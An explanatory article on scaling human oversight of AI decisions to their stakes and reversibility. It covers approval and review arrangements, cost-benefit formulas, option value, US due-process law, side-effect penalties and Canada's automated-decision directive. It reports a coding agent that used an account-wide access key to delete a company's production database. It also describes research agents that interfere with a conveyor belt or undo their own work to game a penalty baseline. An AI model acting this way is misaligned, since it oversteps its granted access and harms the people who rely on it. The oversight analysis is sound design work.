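# Scaling human oversight of AI decisions to their stakes and reversibility

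## What it means to match oversight to stakes and reversibility

Human oversight of an AI system means any arrangement that lets a person check, stop, change or undo what the system decides or does. Few organisations can apply it evenly, because approving every step of a busy system would take up all of a person's time. Many laws, military rules and software products therefore require more human involvement where an error would do more harm or be harder to correct. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2026), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, likewise advises formal and fail-safe oversight of automated decisions where the risk to people's rights is high, and lighter arrangements where it is low.

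An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as files, email or payment services. Suppose a company tells an agent to clear out old material, and the agent plans to move a draft to the trash and permanently delete the customer database. Only the database deletion should wait for a person's approval. Asking would interrupt somebody for about a minute in either case, but a mistake with the draft is much easier to undo. Google Drive, for example, keeps a trashed file for 30 days, during which the owner can restore it with a couple of clicks. If the agent deletes the wrong database and no copy survives, the company permanently loses its record of who its customers are, so a person has to check the decision before the agent acts.

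### Stakes and reversibility are separate

How much human oversight an AI decision needs depends on its stakes and its reversibility. The stakes are how much harm a wrong decision would cause, counting both how severe the harm is and how many people it affects. Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo the decision's effects.

Some frameworks combine stakes and reversibility into one measure. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* defines an impact as severe because of its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) or its irremediability (how hard it is to restore what people had), any one of which is enough. This definition suits a company deciding which harms deserve its attention. It is less helpful for choosing a safeguard, because a grave but repairable harm calls for quick detection and a good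 repair procedure, while a permanent one calls for a check beforehand.

Harm can be permanent but small. If an agent sends a birthday greeting to the wrong colleague, nobody can undo the mistake once the colleague has read it, but it does little harm.

Harm can also be large but mostly reversible. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company that serves car rental firms, in about nine seconds, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The founder described 30 hours of chaos and the apparent loss of three months of reservations. Railway, which hosted the database, still had backups and restored the data within 30 minutes of the founder reaching its chief executive. Restoring the data did not undo the 30 hours of disruption, and most large harms that people describe as reversible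 leave some lasting damage of this kind.

### Reversibility has degrees

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes according to what recovery would take.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since the action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
| Restorable | The agent puts back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
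| Compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can remove again |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to a system |
| Irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it | Sending confidential text to an outsider |

They keep this scale apart from severity, on the ground that a compensable action can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

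Recovery may be partial even where it looks complete. Restoring a saved copy of a file removes the agent's mistake, but it also removes anything a colleague has added since. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat whether later work survives as a separate test from whether the original state returns. Disclosing information is harder to undo, because people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted.

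Whether an action is reversible also depends on cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course in the middle of a task, counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation would be prohibitively expensive. By that definition, the same loss of ledgers may be irreversible for a shopkeeper but reversible for a bank that can pay specialists to reconstruct them.

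An undo command can also work as intended and leave the harm in place. Reverting a file on one's own computer does not withdraw a release that customers have already downloaded, so *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences as well as by the command. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for organisations that deploy agents, makes a similar distinction. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong hour can easily rebook it, but a change that triggers later obligations, such as a contract or a sale, is much harder to reverse.

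An error can be reversed only if somebody notices it in time. If an agent mistakenly moves a file to a trash folder that deletes its contents after 30 days, the file can be recovered on day 29 but not on day 31. When a booking system goes down, customers call within minutes. An automated pension payment that is slightly too low may be just as easy to correct, but it will stay uncorrected if the pensioner never finds out.

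Designers can lengthen the time available to undo an action. At the time of the PocketOS incident, Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website. The same deletion took effect immediately if made through the API, the channel by which other software sends instructions, and the agent used the API. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, according to one of its engineers, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Reversibility therefore depends on the system as well as the action, and an organisation that finds an action too dangerous to leave unattended can sometimes make it safer instead of having a person supervise it.

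### Approval, supervision and review

Under prior approval, which many writers call human-in-the-loop, a person must agree before a decision takes effect. For example, a car may ask its driver to confirm each lane change and stay in its lane until the driver does. Baum and Laux (2026) give this example in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* and compare the person to a gate, because the process produces no decision without the person's contribution.

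Under live supervision, often called human-on-the-loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The same car may choose a new route around a traffic jam, and the driver can overrule that choice. Baum and Laux call this person a switch, someone who can redirect a process that would otherwise run without them.

Requiring approval and allowing a veto lead to different results when the person does nothing. If the employee in charge of payments has gone to lunch, a screen that waits for someone to press "approve" pays nobody, while a similar-looking screen that pays in 30 seconds unless someone presses "cancel" makes every payment.

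In after-the-fact review, a person checks decisions once they have taken effect, by audit, sampling or appeal. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who read the logs of students' conversations with an AI and give feedback on its answers. By then the student has already read any wrong answer, so the tutors mostly protect later students. An appeal, by contrast, can overturn the individual decision, provided its effects are still reversible.

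Sources agree more on the arrangements than on what to call them. Baum and Laux count periodic audits as a form of human-on-the-loop, whereas *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the term "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate results. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) focuses on real-time oversight, because an operator can then still intervene before an output takes effect. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also count slower work as oversight. In their example, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, while a system designer watches for a decline in the model's performance over many patients and eventually retrains it.

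After-the-fact review protects the person affected only if someone can still repair the damage. Live supervision works only if the supervisor can notice an error early enough to act. Prior approval works even when the damage can't be repaired, which is the main reason to reserve it for grave and irreversible decisions. But it delays correct decisions as well as wrong ones, so it is worth having only where it prevents more harm than the delay causes.

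Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes four levels of human involvement with AI agents. At the closest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent asks for approval at significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it asks only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the loosest level, it doesn't ask for approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

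How well prior approval works also depends on the reviewer. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI decisions that a human reviewer notices and stops, and the residual loss is the expected harm that remains after a safeguard is applied. An approval step with a catch rate of zero adds a delay without reducing the residual loss. According to Gaube and colleagues, detection depends on whether the error is visible and whether the overseer can recognise it, and even then the available intervention has to work.

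Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. IMDA warns that it is especially likely when the system has performed reliably in the past.

### Limits and prohibitions

A rule can also protect people without requiring anyone to watch or approve, for example by limiting what the system may do. A company can let an agent read a database but not write to it, or cap its spending. IMDA recommends giving agents only the tools and data that a task needs, and enforcing this through access controls, since an agent may not follow a written instruction to leave a tool alone. In the PocketOS case, the agent had found an access key to the whole customer account. Railway also issued keys limited to a single project or environment, and a key limited to the test environment would probably have prevented the agent from accessing the production database.

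Limits set in advance suit actions that happen too fast for a person to review. Nobody can approve or veto emergency braking as it happens, but Baum and Laux point out that a person can set its sensitivity and trigger distance beforehand and revise them after seeing how the car behaves.

The other way is to forbid using the system for the task. People then do the task themselves, or no one does it. A prohibition does not depend on anyone's vigilance, but it gives up whatever benefit the system would have brought.

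### Sorting cases and setting requirements

Most rules that scale oversight do so through risk tiers. A risk tier is a class of systems, uses, decisions or actions that determines which safeguards are required. People have to sort cases into tiers and decide what each tier requires.

Dayos, a Singapore-based software company that IMDA presents as a case study, went through both steps before it let an agent handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, were low in severity and fully reversible. Another 30%, such as repairs to the connections between business systems, fell in the middle. The remaining 10% included security changes and new software releases.

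Dayos then set requirements for each tier. In the lowest tier, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits some of its decisions. In the middle tier, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent may not touch anything in the top tier. Dayos thus uses after-the-fact review, prior approval and prohibition in one IT department.

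The two steps can fail independently. Dayos places "access requests" in its lowest tier and "permission modifications" in its highest, yet granting someone access usually means modifying a permission, so the safeguard depends heavily on how the company distinguishes the two. A misclassified request gets the wrong safeguard, however good the safeguards are. The company could also sort every request correctly and still gain little from the middle tier if its engineers approved proposals without reading them. Waghmare and Sufi separate the same two steps in software, with a classifier that assigns the class and a gate that applies the organisation's policy on when to ask a person. An organisation can then tighten the policy without relabelling every action.

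Rules also differ in whether they classify systems, uses or individual decisions. Some classify a whole system, such as a medical product that a regulator assesses once before it goes on sale. Others classify each use of a system. IMDA, for example, treats executing financial transactions as a riskier use of a language model than summarising internal meetings with the same model, because errors in transactions do more damage. Rules can also classify individual decisions, as when a bank lets software grant small loans but sends large ones to a loan officer.

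The smallest unit to which oversight can be matched is a single action. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system whose agents operate a web browser. Its developers mark scrolling a page as never irreversible, uploading a file as always irreversible, and clicking a button as possibly irreversible. The agents can scroll without approval but need the user's approval to upload a file, and a second AI model decides whether a particular click needs approval too.

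Classifying a whole system or use happens in advance, which leaves time for argument and evidence, but it puts a product's harmless and dangerous decisions in the same tier. Classifying single actions can pick out the one dangerous step in an otherwise harmless task, but it has to happen while the agent is working, and software usually has to do it. The name of an action may not be enough to classify it. When Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held drafts and then restored the tabs, the full text came back in some tests and an empty box in others, depending on the browser and how the page stored its text.

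## When a human check is worth its cost

A human check is worth having when it prevents more harm than it costs. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate, L the loss if a wrong decision stands, and k the cost of the check. Without a reviewer, the expected loss from a decision is p × L. A reviewer who stops a share c of the errors lowers it to p × (1 − c) × L. On average the check therefore prevents a loss of p × c × L, and it pays when

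p × c × L > k

The cost k includes the reviewer's wages, the delay, and the business lost when reviewers reject correct decisions by mistake. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time, the reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of its correct decisions, and each of these mistakes costs the company $5,000 in lost business. The mistakes then add an average of $49 to the cost of each review.

### Making errors cheaper

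Suppose an agent proposes a change to a company's billing records. The change has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a wrong change would cost the company $500,000.

| Safeguard | Expected loss per change |
|---|---|
| None | $10,000 |
| Reviewer who catches 60% of errors | $4,000 |
| Reviewer who catches 5% of errors | $9,500 |
| Backup, no reviewer | about $140 |

If each review costs $1,000, the first is worth paying for because it prevents $6,000 of expected loss. The second prevents only $500, so the company would do better without it.

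Making an action reversible can be better than reviewing it. The backup in the last row works 99% of the time, and restoring the records from it costs $2,000. When it fails, the company bears the full loss. An error then costs about $7,000 on average, and 2% of that is $140. Reversibility thus enters the formula through L. Once the company has the backup, even the better reviewer would prevent only about another $84 in losses per change, so the $1,000 review is no longer worth its cost.

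The $140 figure leaves out the cost of keeping the backup, and it holds only if somebody notices the error before the backup expires. If half of the wrong changes went unnoticed until the backup expired, the expected loss would be about $5,070, more than with the 60% reviewer.

A more capable AI model can lower p, but it can't make an error easier to repair. *Revisable by Design* gives a short proof for the case where a user changes the instructions partway through an agent's task. If the agent has already taken a step that conflicts with the new instructions, and that step has no exact inverse, then no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. Developers can reduce the compensation needed only by changing the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a cancel function or leaving the irreversible step until last.

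The formula also shows why a model's confidence is a poor guide to when a person should step in. Chow proposed in 1970 that a system hand a case to a person whenever the estimated risk of error passes a fixed threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this rule is optimal for a single decision if certain assumptions about losses hold and the risk estimates match real error rates. But an agent may be as likely to email the wrong person as to open the wrong file, and only the email is hard to take back. Suppose a check costs $3 and catches 60% of errors. If opening the wrong file costs $5 to put right, the check can at best break even, however unsure the agent is. If a misdirected email costs $5,000, the check is worth its cost once the chance of error passes 0.1%.

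### What waiting can teach

The formula treats a check as a filter for errors. Economists reached a similar conclusion by asking what a decision-maker gains by postponing an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) studies land development whose consequences are uncertain. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) recounts their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve for recreation or open to logging. Because logging the forest can't be undone, preserving it now keeps both choices open for later, and that has a value of its own while the authorities are still finding out what the forest is worth.

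The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a manual for governments, credits this idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. It uses the term quasi-option value for the amount by which waiting and then choosing beats the best decision available today. Many writers call it option value.

Suppose an action has a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Waiting loses 1 but reveals which outcome would follow, so the decision-maker can act only in the good case. Waiting is therefore worth 7 − 1 = 6 on average, and its option value is the difference, 5.

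If someone could undo the bad outcome for 2, acting first and reversing the action if it went badly would be worth 7 − 0.6 = 6.4, which is more than waiting is worth. In this example, acting first is better as long as undoing costs less than about 3.3.

A human review is a way of waiting to learn, so the cost formula applies to it in the same way. If an action has a 0.3 chance of being bad (p) and a bad action causes a loss of 20 (L), a perfect reviewer prevents an expected loss of 6, and the check costs 1. If a bad action can be undone at a cost of 2, L falls to 2 and the check prevents an expected loss of only 0.6, which is less than it costs. Most reviewers are imperfect. When L is 20, a reviewer who catches a fraction c of bad cases prevents an expected loss of 6 × c, so the check is better than acting at once only if the reviewer catches more than one bad case in six.

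Waiting has no value if nobody learns anything from it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not development goes ahead. That assumption fits a bank that holds a suspicious payment overnight if the customer is likely to call about it. Nobody learns anything from a request in an approval queue until a reviewer opens it, and then the reviewer still needs evidence that the AI didn't have or didn't use properly. Sometimes the only way to learn is to act, and then a small reversible trial is worth more than a delay.

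Few studies have measured how much option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues. They found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. An organisation deciding where to put its reviewers will probably also gain more from a good estimate of how much harm each kind of error does than from an estimate of option value.

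### Irreversible and catastrophic harm

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, applies option value to regulation. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay extra for an "option" to prevent it later, with the amount depending on the details. He calls this rule the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle.

Irreversibility alone justifies very little. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special precautions. He treats irreversibility as something that makes an already serious harm worse. Similarly, someone who asks an American court to halt a project before trial must show that the harm would be both serious and irreparable.

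He describes a second meaning of irreversible, which the cost formula handles badly. People who mourn an extinct species are mourning the loss of something unique, which they don't value on the same scale as money. Some AI decisions carry losses of this kind. If a faulty risk score leads a court to take a child away from its parents for three years, the state can pay damages, but it can't give the family those years. An agency can still enter a very large L for such cases and will probably reach the right conclusion about review, but doing so hides a judgement that somebody ought to make openly.

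Sunstein's companion principle, set out in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), calls for special precautions against the worst case when the potential harm is catastrophic. He bases it partly on human failings. People sometimes fail to grasp how much a catastrophic loss matters even at a low probability, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. The principle also rests on the difference between risk, where someone can estimate the probabilities, and uncertainty, where no one can estimate p and so no one can compute p × c × L.

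Average losses can be misleading even when the probabilities are known. A large bank that makes thousands of decisions can treat a 2% chance of losing $500,000 as a cost of $10,000 each time. A company with $300,000 in cash can't, because the first such loss would put it out of business. A check may therefore be worth more to that company than the formula gives.

### The harm done by delay

The main objection to extra caution is that delay can also do permanent harm. Sunstein raises this objection against his own principle. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions avoids one irreversible harm, but it commits money to equipment whose cost can't be recovered, and it may push countries towards nuclear power, which also carries irreversible risks. He concludes that the decision depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side. The OECD similarly argues that postponing climate policy until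 the science improves may let the damage grow.

Waiting for a human check can cause harm, and that harm should count against the check. Suppose a bank's software suspects that a thief is emptying a customer's account and proposes to freeze it. If a person must approve the freeze, the customer is safe from being locked out by mistake, but the thief may move the money beyond recovery while the request waits. The bank therefore shouldn't require prior approval for every serious action. It should let the software freeze the account at once and have a person review the freeze within the hour, because a short freeze is much easier to undo than a theft.

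Whichever option rules out the others calls for caution, and sometimes that option is doing nothing. When acting and waiting could both do permanent harm, a slow, careful review isn't necessarily the safe choice. An organisation may need a reviewer on duty at night, or a temporary measure that prevents both harms until a reviewer is available.

### The same balance in American law

American courts weigh nearly the same quantities when they decide what procedures the government must follow before it takes something from someone. The leading case is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after finding that he was no longer disabled. He could get a full hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

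The Court set out three factors. The first is the private interest at stake, which corresponds to L. The second combines the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure with the probable value of an additional safeguard, which corresponds to p and c. The third is the government's interest, including the money and administrative work the safeguard would require, which corresponds to most of k.

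Reversibility was a major factor in the decision. A claimant who eventually won received all the missed payments, so the Court considered only the harm of going without the money in the meantime. It contrasted the case with *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case in which it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare. Losing welfare could leave recipients with nothing to live on while they waited. Disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, and the Court thought a disabled worker was more likely to have other support.

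The Court also doubted that a hearing would catch many more errors. Disability decisions rested mainly on written medical reports, which officials could assess without a hearing, and claimants could already see the evidence and respond in writing. In the formula, c should count only the errors that the new safeguard would catch and the existing ones would miss.

The parties disagreed sharply about p. Claimants who appealed after a first reconsideration won 58.6% of the time. The reversal rate was 12.2% across all denials of benefits, and 3.3% excluding errors that officials corrected at reconsideration, typically within two months. The 58.6% figure covers only people who thought their case was worth appealing, so it is a poor guide to the average decision. The Court treated none of these rates as decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. Anyone who estimates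 an AI system's error rate from complaints or appeals has the same problem, because the people who appeal are not a random sample and those who never learn of an error don't appeal.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It accepted that the delay between the end of payments and a decision after a hearing exceeded one year, and that the hardship could be significant, but it held that the existing procedure was enough. Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, pointed out in dissent that after the payments stopped, a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and creditors had repossessed their furniture, so the parents and children slept in one bed. The dissent is persuasive on this point, because a year without payments is long enough to cause losses, such as the loss of a home, that back pay doesn't reverse.

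The legal test differs from the formula in two ways. The Court said that financial cost alone can't decide the question, and it didn't multiply any quantities together. It also described notice and a chance to respond as the essence of due process. The formula has no term for that chance, which a person may be owed even when it rarely changes the result.

### Measuring irreversibility

Estimating L by hand works for a few known types of decision, but an agent in varied surroundings will meet situations for which nobody has estimated it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have therefore tried to measure irreversibility directly. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

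Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from a simple case. An agent has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands in the shortest path. If the reward covers only speed, the agent will break the vase. Forbidding all irreversible actions would save it, but would also stop an agent from making an omelette, since that requires breaking eggs. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

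total reward = task reward − β × deviation

The deviation measures how far the agent has changed the world from some baseline, and β sets its weight. With a suitable β, walking around the vase is worth the extra seconds, and breaking the eggs is worth the penalty because the omelette earns a large reward.

The deviation is hard to measure. One candidate is unreachability, which measures whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. In its simplest form, it is 0 if the agent can certainly return and 1 if it can't. Breaking one vase or a hundred makes the original room unreachable, so both score 1. This measure therefore gives an agent that has already broken one vase no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

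Relative reachability replaces this yes-or-no question with an average. It measures how much harder each possible state of the world is to reach now than it would have been from the baseline, and averages these losses. For example, if a room has three vases that the agent can break but not mend, there are eight possible combinations of whole and broken vases, all reachable while every vase is whole. After one breaks, four remain reachable, so the penalty is 0.5. After all three break, only one remains, and the penalty is 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion. With a hundred vases, it would still be 0.5 after the first broke and would approach 1 after all of them had.

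Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route meant pushing the box into a corner, where it would stay for good. Unreachability gave the maximum penalty for pushing the box in any direction, so the agent took the shortest route. Relative reachability gave a larger penalty for the corner, because a cornered box rules out more later arrangements, and with a suitable baseline the agent took the slightly longer route.

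Counting arrangements doesn't measure their worth, so a cheap vase counts as much as a priceless one. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposes a measure that can capture more than reachability, which is how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of a set of other goals. Breaking a vase lowers the agent's ability to achieve any goal that needs the vase. The goals don't have to be well chosen. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that in simple environments even randomly generated goals led agents to avoid side effects that nobody had specified. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that one random goal was enough in a more complicated setting, with a modest loss in performance.

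*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes practical problems with the original method. Developers must work out how well the agent could do at every extra goal, have no principled way to decide how cautious to make it, and get no guarantee about how often it will still do harm. The paper's own method adjusts the level of caution while the agent runs, so it can guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

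The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent any permanent change, including changes that other people want. In one test environment, it took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. It collected its reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then put the vase back because it would have smashed without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and following the consequences of each forward in time.

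Under that last baseline, doing nothing never receives a penalty, so the measure can't account for the harm of delay. An agent that watches a pipe leak into a basement receives no penalty, and only the task reward can give it a reason to turn off the water. Whoever writes the reward therefore has to include the harm of inaction.

Later work applies similar ideas to agents built on language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites earlier research in which a system learned from the order of events which actions are reversible. For example, whole vases become broken ones, but never the reverse. *POLAR* (2026) scores each call that an agent makes to a tool. Calls with an exact inverse score highest, calls that further steps can only partly make up for score lower, and calls with no remedy score 0. Some calls count as reversible only while a condition holds, as with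 a booking that can be canceled until Friday. As a comparison, *POLAR* uses a language model that must answer either "reversible" or "irreversible".

*POLAR*'s scale distinguishes good remedies from poor ones but gives every call without a remedy a 0. Sending one customer's address to a stranger scores the same as sending a million addresses, so an organisation that uses such a score still needs a separate estimate of the stakes.

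### When detection comes too late

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists in the US Federal Reserve system writing in a personal capacity, argue that no amount of checking is enough for certain harms. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, they model AI agents that can do both recoverable and irreversible financial damage. A firm in their model has three kinds of safeguard. It can review and block actions, make actions easier to reverse, and make some irreversible actions impossible for the agent.

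Nagaraj and Lee look at the worst cases instead of the average, using expected shortfall, which here means the average loss in the worst 1% of the agent's sessions. Suppose 0.59% of sessions end in an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. Those sessions make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the expected shortfall is at least about $29,700, even if the firm eliminates every recoverable loss. If the firm will tolerate only $2,500, no amount of review or reversibility can meet that limit, and the firm has to prevent at least some of the irreversible actions. In their simulation, where some losses were much larger than $50,000, the expected shortfall was almost $148,000. They chose all these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from real systems.

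The proof makes several technical assumptions about how losses add up and how safeguards reduce them, and it considers a fixed list of attack scenarios. Its conclusion that review doesn't help depends mostly on one further assumption, that review can't stop an irreversible action at all, which makes the result unsurprising. That assumption fits review after the fact and live supervision of an agent that moves money in milliseconds, but not cases where a person must approve the action beforehand.

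Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this limitation. If review blocks a share q of the irreversible actions, the minimum loss falls to 1 − q times its original size. In their example, a reviewer who blocked 92% of them would bring the $29,700 minimum loss below the firm's limit, and the theorem would no longer rule out relying on review. With the larger losses in the simulation, the reviewer would have to block more than 98%. Prevention is therefore not logically necessary when a person can intervene in time, but a firm that relies on review instead needs reviewers to block a very high share of irreversible actions.

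In one of their simulations, review could also stop some catastrophes, but it could not reduce them below about 6.6 in every 10,000 sessions. At that rate, an agent that handles a million sessions a year would still cause about 660 irreversible losses. Firms with agents that handle many sessions therefore have good reason to prefer limits over review for the most serious actions, even where reviewers do well.

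Prevention and review are also less distinct than the theorem implies. Nagaraj and Lee's examples of prevention include sending an irreversible action through a separately authorised path that the agent doesn't control. A payment that a bank employee must release from another system would qualify. This is prior approval that the agent can't bypass, and how well it protects the bank depends on how well the employee checks the payment.

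A second problem, for firms that run many agents, is that the cost formula treats each decision separately, but agents built on one model can fail together when that model has a flaw. In another simulation, a single agent needed $2,245 in reserve to cover its recoverable losses in a bad case. With 256 agents whose faults were independent, each needed $153, because some agents' good luck offset others' bad luck. When the 256 agents shared a model, each needed $782. A reviewer who sees one decision at a time may miss a shared flaw because no single decision looks unusual.

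The formula can also help a company decide whether a preventive limit is justified despite the useful actions it blocks. In the billing example, with no backup, the expected loss from an unreviewed change is $10,000. A reviewer who catches 5% of errors reduces that loss to $9,500 but costs $1,000, for a total of $10,500. If the change is worth $3,000 to the company, the agent shouldn't make it with or without this review. Even with the reviewer who catches 60% of errors, the total is $5,000, which is more than the change is worth. The company should keep the agent away from those records until it has a backup, after which the agent can make the change without a reviewer.

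## Canada's rules for automated government decisions

Canada's federal government decides how much human involvement an automated decision needs by scoring the system that makes it. The rules are in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that supports the cabinet committee overseeing federal spending and administration. Before using a system, a federal department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the whole system in one of four risk tiers, called impact levels, which determine the safeguards the department must provide.

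*Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026) traces the rules to a 2017 white paper by Michael Karlin, a Secretariat employee. The directive took effect in April 2019. Since April 2020, departments have had to comply with it for any system they develop or buy.

### Who and what the directive covers

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its founding statute, so the directive doesn't cover decisions about people's federal taxes. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, although the Department of National Defence is not.

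The directive covers administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a benefit, admitting a traveller to Canada and hiring a public servant. A system is covered even if it only helps an officer decide, for example by scoring or summarising an application. The system doesn't have to use AI, since hand-written rules can also replace an officer's judgement.

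The directive doesn't cover systems that involve no judgement, such as a program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age limit, or a chatbot that directs people to government websites. It also exempts systems used only for research and systems from before April 2020 that haven't been significantly modified. National security systems are formally exempt too, but the Secretariat wants departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.

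### The four impact levels

The levels reflect how large a decision's effects are, how long they last, and whether they can be reversed. This table gives the main requirements in the 2023 version of the directive.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible and short-term | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
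| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

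Levels III and IV thus require prior approval of every decision. The department must also build specific points for human intervention into the process leading to each decision. Instead of peer review, a department may publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

At Levels I and II, people are protected mostly by review after a decision is made. Departments must monitor outcomes at every level and tell people how to challenge a decision. From Level II up, anyone refused a benefit or service must also receive an explanation, which makes it easier to notice an error and appeal.

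The requirement for a human decision mainly affects fully automated systems. If a Level III system only gives an officer a recommendation, the officer already makes the final decision, so the higher level adds training and senior approval but doesn't add another person to the decision.

The descriptions also treat larger harms as harder to reverse, so neither a grave but repairable harm nor a trivial but permanent one fits neatly into one column of the table.

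### What changed in 2025

The Secretariat adopted a revised directive in 2025 after its fourth review. Departments had until June 24, 2026 to bring systems they had developed or bought before June 24, 2025 into compliance, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

Most of the changes Mabkhout describes concern preparation and testing. A department must now formally approve the final results of its impact assessment, as well as complete and publish them. It must test for anything that could infringe human rights and freedoms, whereas the 2023 text mentioned only unintended bias and other unfair factors. It must now check the data used to train a system, as well as the data the system receives once it is running. The directive now relies on a definition of AI that another federal policy takes from the OECD, instead of its own.

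The central rule is unchanged. Mabkhout reports that the adopted text requires a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed stronger reporting rules in a consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Each department would have sent the Secretariat a summary of how its system met the requirements, and the Secretariat would have published an annual overview. The Secretariat rejected both ideas after the consultation, according to its *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025), but it agreed to extend training at Levels III and IV to cover a system's effects on privacy, fairness and human rights.

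### How the questionnaire sets the level

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* divides the questions into six areas.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
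| Data | 16 | 55 |

The points add up to a raw impact score, and that score as a percentage of 169 determines the level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II covers 26% to 50%, Level III covers 51% to 75%, and Level IV covers 76% and above.

One of the 20 impact questions is about reversibility. The possible answers, listed in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), are "reversible", "likely reversible", "difficult to reverse" and "irreversible". These closely match the descriptions of the four levels. A separate question covers how long the effects last.

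The Secretariat's guide lists the maximum points for each area but not the points for each answer. In two published assessments of employment insurance systems, "reversible" scored 1 point. If each worse answer adds one more point, "irreversible" scores 4, or 2.4% of the total. Changing the answer from "reversible" to "irreversible" would then raise a system's score by less than two percentage points. Even a score of 8 for "irreversible" would be less than 5% of the total.

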